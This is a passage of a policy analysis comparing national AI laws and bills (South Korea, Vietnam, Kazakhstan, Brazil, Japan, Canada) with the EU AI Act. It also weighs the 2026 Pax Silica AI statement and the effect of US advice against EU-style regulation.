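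AI hiring tools are easier to split by market than iPhones. The Bengaluru start-up would probably keep the recruiter's button for overriding a ranking in every version, since removing it would save nothing. But it would have no reason to repeat its tests on German CVs for an employer in Mumbai, or to write the EU's technical documentation for a customer in Dubai. Companies can also hold a product back from Europe, as Apple and Meta have done.

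General-purpose AI models are harder to split into regional versions, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world. If the developer tests that model for the ability to help make weapons and fixes what it finds, everyone gets the safer model. Most of the large American developers signed the EU's code of practice for such models in 2025, although Meta refused. It is hard to know how much of their testing is due to EU rules, because several of them had published safety frameworks before the EU's duties began, and California now requires such frameworks too.

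Legislatures had an incentive to copy the EU's privacy law that they don't have with the AI Act. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, a status it granted to Japan in 2019 and South Korea in 2021. A company in Seoul can therefore receive customer data from Paris without special contracts. The AI Act does not exempt foreign companies from its paperwork when their own countries have similar laws.

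Privacy legislators could also learn from experience. European countries agreed on the basic principles of data protection in a 1981 treaty, and the EU adopted a directive on it in 1995. By the time Brazil copied the GDPR, courts and companies had worked with its ideas for decades. Nobody has yet had to comply with the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed. Legislators in Brazil or Kenya who want to know whether those duties work have a good reason to wait, regardless of what the US advises.

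The EU's supporters seem to have noticed that other countries are taking different approaches. ECDPM, one of the organisers of the New Delhi side event at which Brando Benifei was due to speak, said it would include countries in the Global South that were developing approaches "beyond the EU's 'risk-based' framework".

### Six laws and bills

The table compares five national laws or bills with the EU's, along with a Canadian bill that failed.

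| Country | Status | Features shared with the EU AI Act | Main features left out | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024; in force since 22 January 2026 | Heavier duties in sensitive areas, including hiring and loans; labels for AI output; a computing threshold for safety duties | Banned uses; fines based on turnover; most duties on deployers | 30 million won (about €18,000) |
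| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Passed December 2025; in force since 1 March 2026 | Risk levels; conformity assessment; transparency duties; some prohibited acts | Much of the technical detail, which it leaves to the government | No amounts in the law itself |
| Kazakhstan, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Signed November 2025; in force since January 2026 | Risk levels; bans on manipulation and social scoring | CE marking; fines based on turnover | Fines under the code of administrative offences |
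| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; before the Chamber of Deputies when the summit opened | Banned and high-risk uses; impact assessments; duties for general-purpose models | CE marking; fines on worldwide turnover | 2% of turnover in Brazil, up to R$50 million (about €8 million) per violation |
| Japan, AI promotion act | Passed May 2025; fully in force since September 2025 | Almost nothing | Risk levels, bans and compulsory assessments | None |
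| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Proposed June 2022; lapsed January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems | A list of banned uses | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

None of these governments adopted the EU's AI law in full. Most borrowed its risk categories or arrived at similar ones, then set their own requirements for each.

A law can resemble the EU's AI Act without being copied from it. Canada has sorted its own government's automated decision systems into four levels of impact since 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Regulators of medicines and machinery have classified products by risk for much longer. The evidence of European influence is stronger where a country has the same unusual bans, as Kazakhstan does on social scoring and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. But Kazakhstan's law forbids using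 AI to read people's emotions without their consent, while the EU's ban for employers and schools applies even with consent.

South Korea has gone furthest in putting such a law into practice. Its duties for "high-impact" AI began 22 months before the EU's duties for its listed high-risk areas are due to start. High-impact areas include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, lending and the assessment of schoolchildren. A company that supplies AI in these areas must manage risks, provide for human oversight, plan how to explain the system's results and keep records. The threshold for extra safety duties is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's and the same as California's.

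Complying with the law would cost the Bengaluru start-up much less in South Korea than in Germany. Its hiring tool would count as high-impact, so it would still need a plan for managing risks and a way for people to intervene. But it probably would not need a representative in the country, because only foreign companies above certain thresholds, such as a million Korean users a day, must appoint one. Its customers would have few duties, since the Act is aimed at businesses that develop AI or offer it to others.

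The maximum Korean fine is roughly €19,000, which is tiny by European standards. The ministry can fine a company for failing to tell users about AI, for not appointing a required representative, or for disobeying an order to correct a violation. It can fine a company for careless risk management only if the company disobeys such an order. It has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, except perhaps in serious cases. Korean companies still complained about the law's vague terms, as European companies do about the EU's, since even when fines are small they have to pay to find out what the law means.

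Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law that combines duties for companies with industrial policy. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and must notify the science and technology ministry before putting a high- or medium-risk system into use. The prime minister decides which high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside body. The definition of high risk covers harm to national security and the public interest as well as to individuals' health and rights, which gives the state more room than in Europe to decide what is dangerous. Companies with systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health care, education and finance. The law also sets up a national fund for AI development and a sandbox for experiments.

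Among the AI bills and laws still pending or in force, Brazil's bill is the closest to the EU's law. The version the Senate passed would ban uses of "excessive risk" and attach duties to high-risk ones. It would also give people the right to an explanation and human review of important automated decisions. Senators added a requirement that companies pay authors and artists whose work they use to train AI. Shortly before the vote, they also dropped social media algorithms from the high-risk list after opposition from the right. The maximum fine comes from Brazil's 2018 privacy law, which Brazil copied from the GDPR. This is an example of the Brussels effect working indirectly.

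Japan's law is the closest to what Kratsios recommends. It sets up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister, calls for companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets officials investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights. Officials can respond with guidance or advice but can't impose fines under this law. Other Japanese laws, such as those on copyright, privacy and defamation, still apply. Japan's parliament passed the AI law nine months before the New Delhi summit, after years in which Japanese governments had preferred guidance to binding AI rules.

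### The statement of June 2026

In June, the United States tried to turn its advice into a common position. At the second Pax Silica summit, governments signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. According to Patel (2026), in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance on Technology Cutoff*, Jacob Helberg announced that 35 nations had signed and aligned behind a "pro-growth, pro-innovation" approach to regulation. In an apparent reference to the EU, he added that the future of AI "will not be determined by who regulates first" but by who builds first and builds the most.

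The text of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is much milder. The signatories support policies and frameworks that advance innovation and promote investment. They "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies and citizens can test, deploy and expand "secure and trusted" AI. They also plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, encourage cross-border investment, and explore exporting "our AI stack" together.

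The June declaration doesn't list rules to avoid or mention the EU, risk categories, advance checks or fines. Its signatories express support, plans and aspirations, but they do not promise to repeal or refrain from anything. The pledge in India's February statement to "adopt and mainstream" such regulation was a little stronger. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the June signatories as committing to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations". That is a reasonable guess at what Washington wanted, but it is not in the declaration.

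News reports have sometimes confused the AI statement with the Pax Silica Declaration, which is about supply chains. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories of the declaration by August and 35 of the AI statement. The European Commission signed the declaration on the EU's behalf, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), but this does not commit the EU to anything in the AI statement.

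The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), which counts 35 "countries and regions", confirms that Japan signed the joint statement. India also signed, according to Deccan Chronicle, as did the United Arab Emirates, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that Qatar signed, as did Bahrain's ambassador, although Bahrain had not joined Pax Silica.

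At least one signatory, Estonia, is a member of the EU. *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that Estonia signed on 25 June. It calls the text the "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence", which is almost certainly the same statement. The EU AI Act applies directly in Estonia, and the Estonian government cannot exempt its companies from it. Four days after Estonia signed, the member states gave final approval to the amended Act, which keeps nearly all its original duties. Estonia evidently saw no contradiction between a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and the law that American officials had spent a year criticising.

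South Korea very probably signed as well. *Deputy foreign minister attends Pax Silica Summit* (Ahn, 2026) reports that its second vice foreign minister, Kim Jin-a, gave opening remarks at a session on semiconductors, and that participants agreed to prioritize "innovation-friendly regulatory systems" before the summit adopted the statement. South Korea's AI Basic Act had then been in force for five months. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists Kazakhstan, which also has an AI law with risk levels, as a member of Pax Silica, but membership alone does not prove that it signed the AI statement.

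A government with an EU-style law could sign the text in good faith, because it believes that clear rules bring investment or that "trusted" AI needs someone to check it. To attract so many signatures, the text had to be broad enough to fit both the American position and the European one.

The United States was itself restricting AI. Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", but The National pointed out that the Commerce Department had made Anthropic cut off access to its newest models that same month. Helberg did not answer the newspaper's questions about Anthropic, but he defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, so that nobody could use them to attack America's partners. Virkkunen could have made the same argument for acting before harm occurs.

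Governments may have signed mainly for the chips, investment and goodwill. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. He found few tangible results so far and warns that it will lose relevance unless partners see clear benefits. A country that hopes for American chips has little reason to refuse to endorse innovation, since endorsing it carries little risk and being the only one to refuse may do some harm.

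### Did the warning change anything?

All the laws in the table, and Canada's decision to do without an AI law, came before the American warning in New Delhi, so they can't be used to judge its effect. Governments were already taking only parts of the EU's law before Sriram Krishnan advised against copying it. If a government passes a light AI law next year, it may be doing what Japan did in 2025 rather than responding to the warning.

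The US had already given a warning in Vance's Paris speech, so a government that softened its plans during 2025 could have been responding to that. Vietnam and Kazakhstan still passed their laws nine months or more after the speech, which shows that American disapproval is not always enough to stop a country from regulating AI by risk. Their laws might have been stricter without it.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and had Parliament suspended. The bill would have allowed larger fines, as a share of revenue, than the EU's Act does for most violations. Critics in Canada had attacked it for years, some because it left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations and others because they thought it protected people too little. Many people would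 have credited the White House if the bill had lapsed in March 2026, so a bill's failure after the summit is not enough to show US influence.

Evan Solomon, who became Canada's AI minister in May 2025, said he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. American pressure and Canada's worries about its weak productivity may both have contributed to that. Although Canada had dropped its EU-style bill, the government still wanted action on the most powerful models. In November 2026 it published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), in which the leaders spoke of a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available.

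Brazil would be a better test of the speech's influence, though still a poor one, because its bill was pending when the Americans spoke. The country held a general election in October 2026, which drew legislators' attention away from a long and disputed bill. Publishers, technology companies and artists disagreed about payment for training data. The United States had also been investigating Brazil's digital trade practices since July 2025, as part of a wider dispute that included heavy tariffs. If the Chamber of Deputies weakens the bill, it will be difficult to tell which of these pressures was responsible, and the speech in New Delhi is among the less likely causes.

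Trade talks probably matter more than speeches. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, South Korea promised the United States that its rules on digital services, including online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies. The United States obtained this promise in negotiations over tariffs and investment, and it is much more specific than anything in the June statement. South Korea's AI Basic Act still took effect on schedule two months later.

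The EU was also postponing its own duties for high-risk AI systems during the same months, so a minister who decided in the summer of 2026 to wait could have been influenced by Sriram Krishnan or by the EU's delay. Telling which would require evidence from inside the government, such as a cabinet paper that cites American objections, or a bill that lost particular clauses soon after American officials complained about them.

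The number of signatures on the June statement does not show how much influence it had. Governments that already prefer light rules are the most likely to sign, so the signatories would probably have lighter laws even if the statement had no influence. Japan did not need to change anything. India, by contrast, signed and then moved in the other direction, towards its own AI law.
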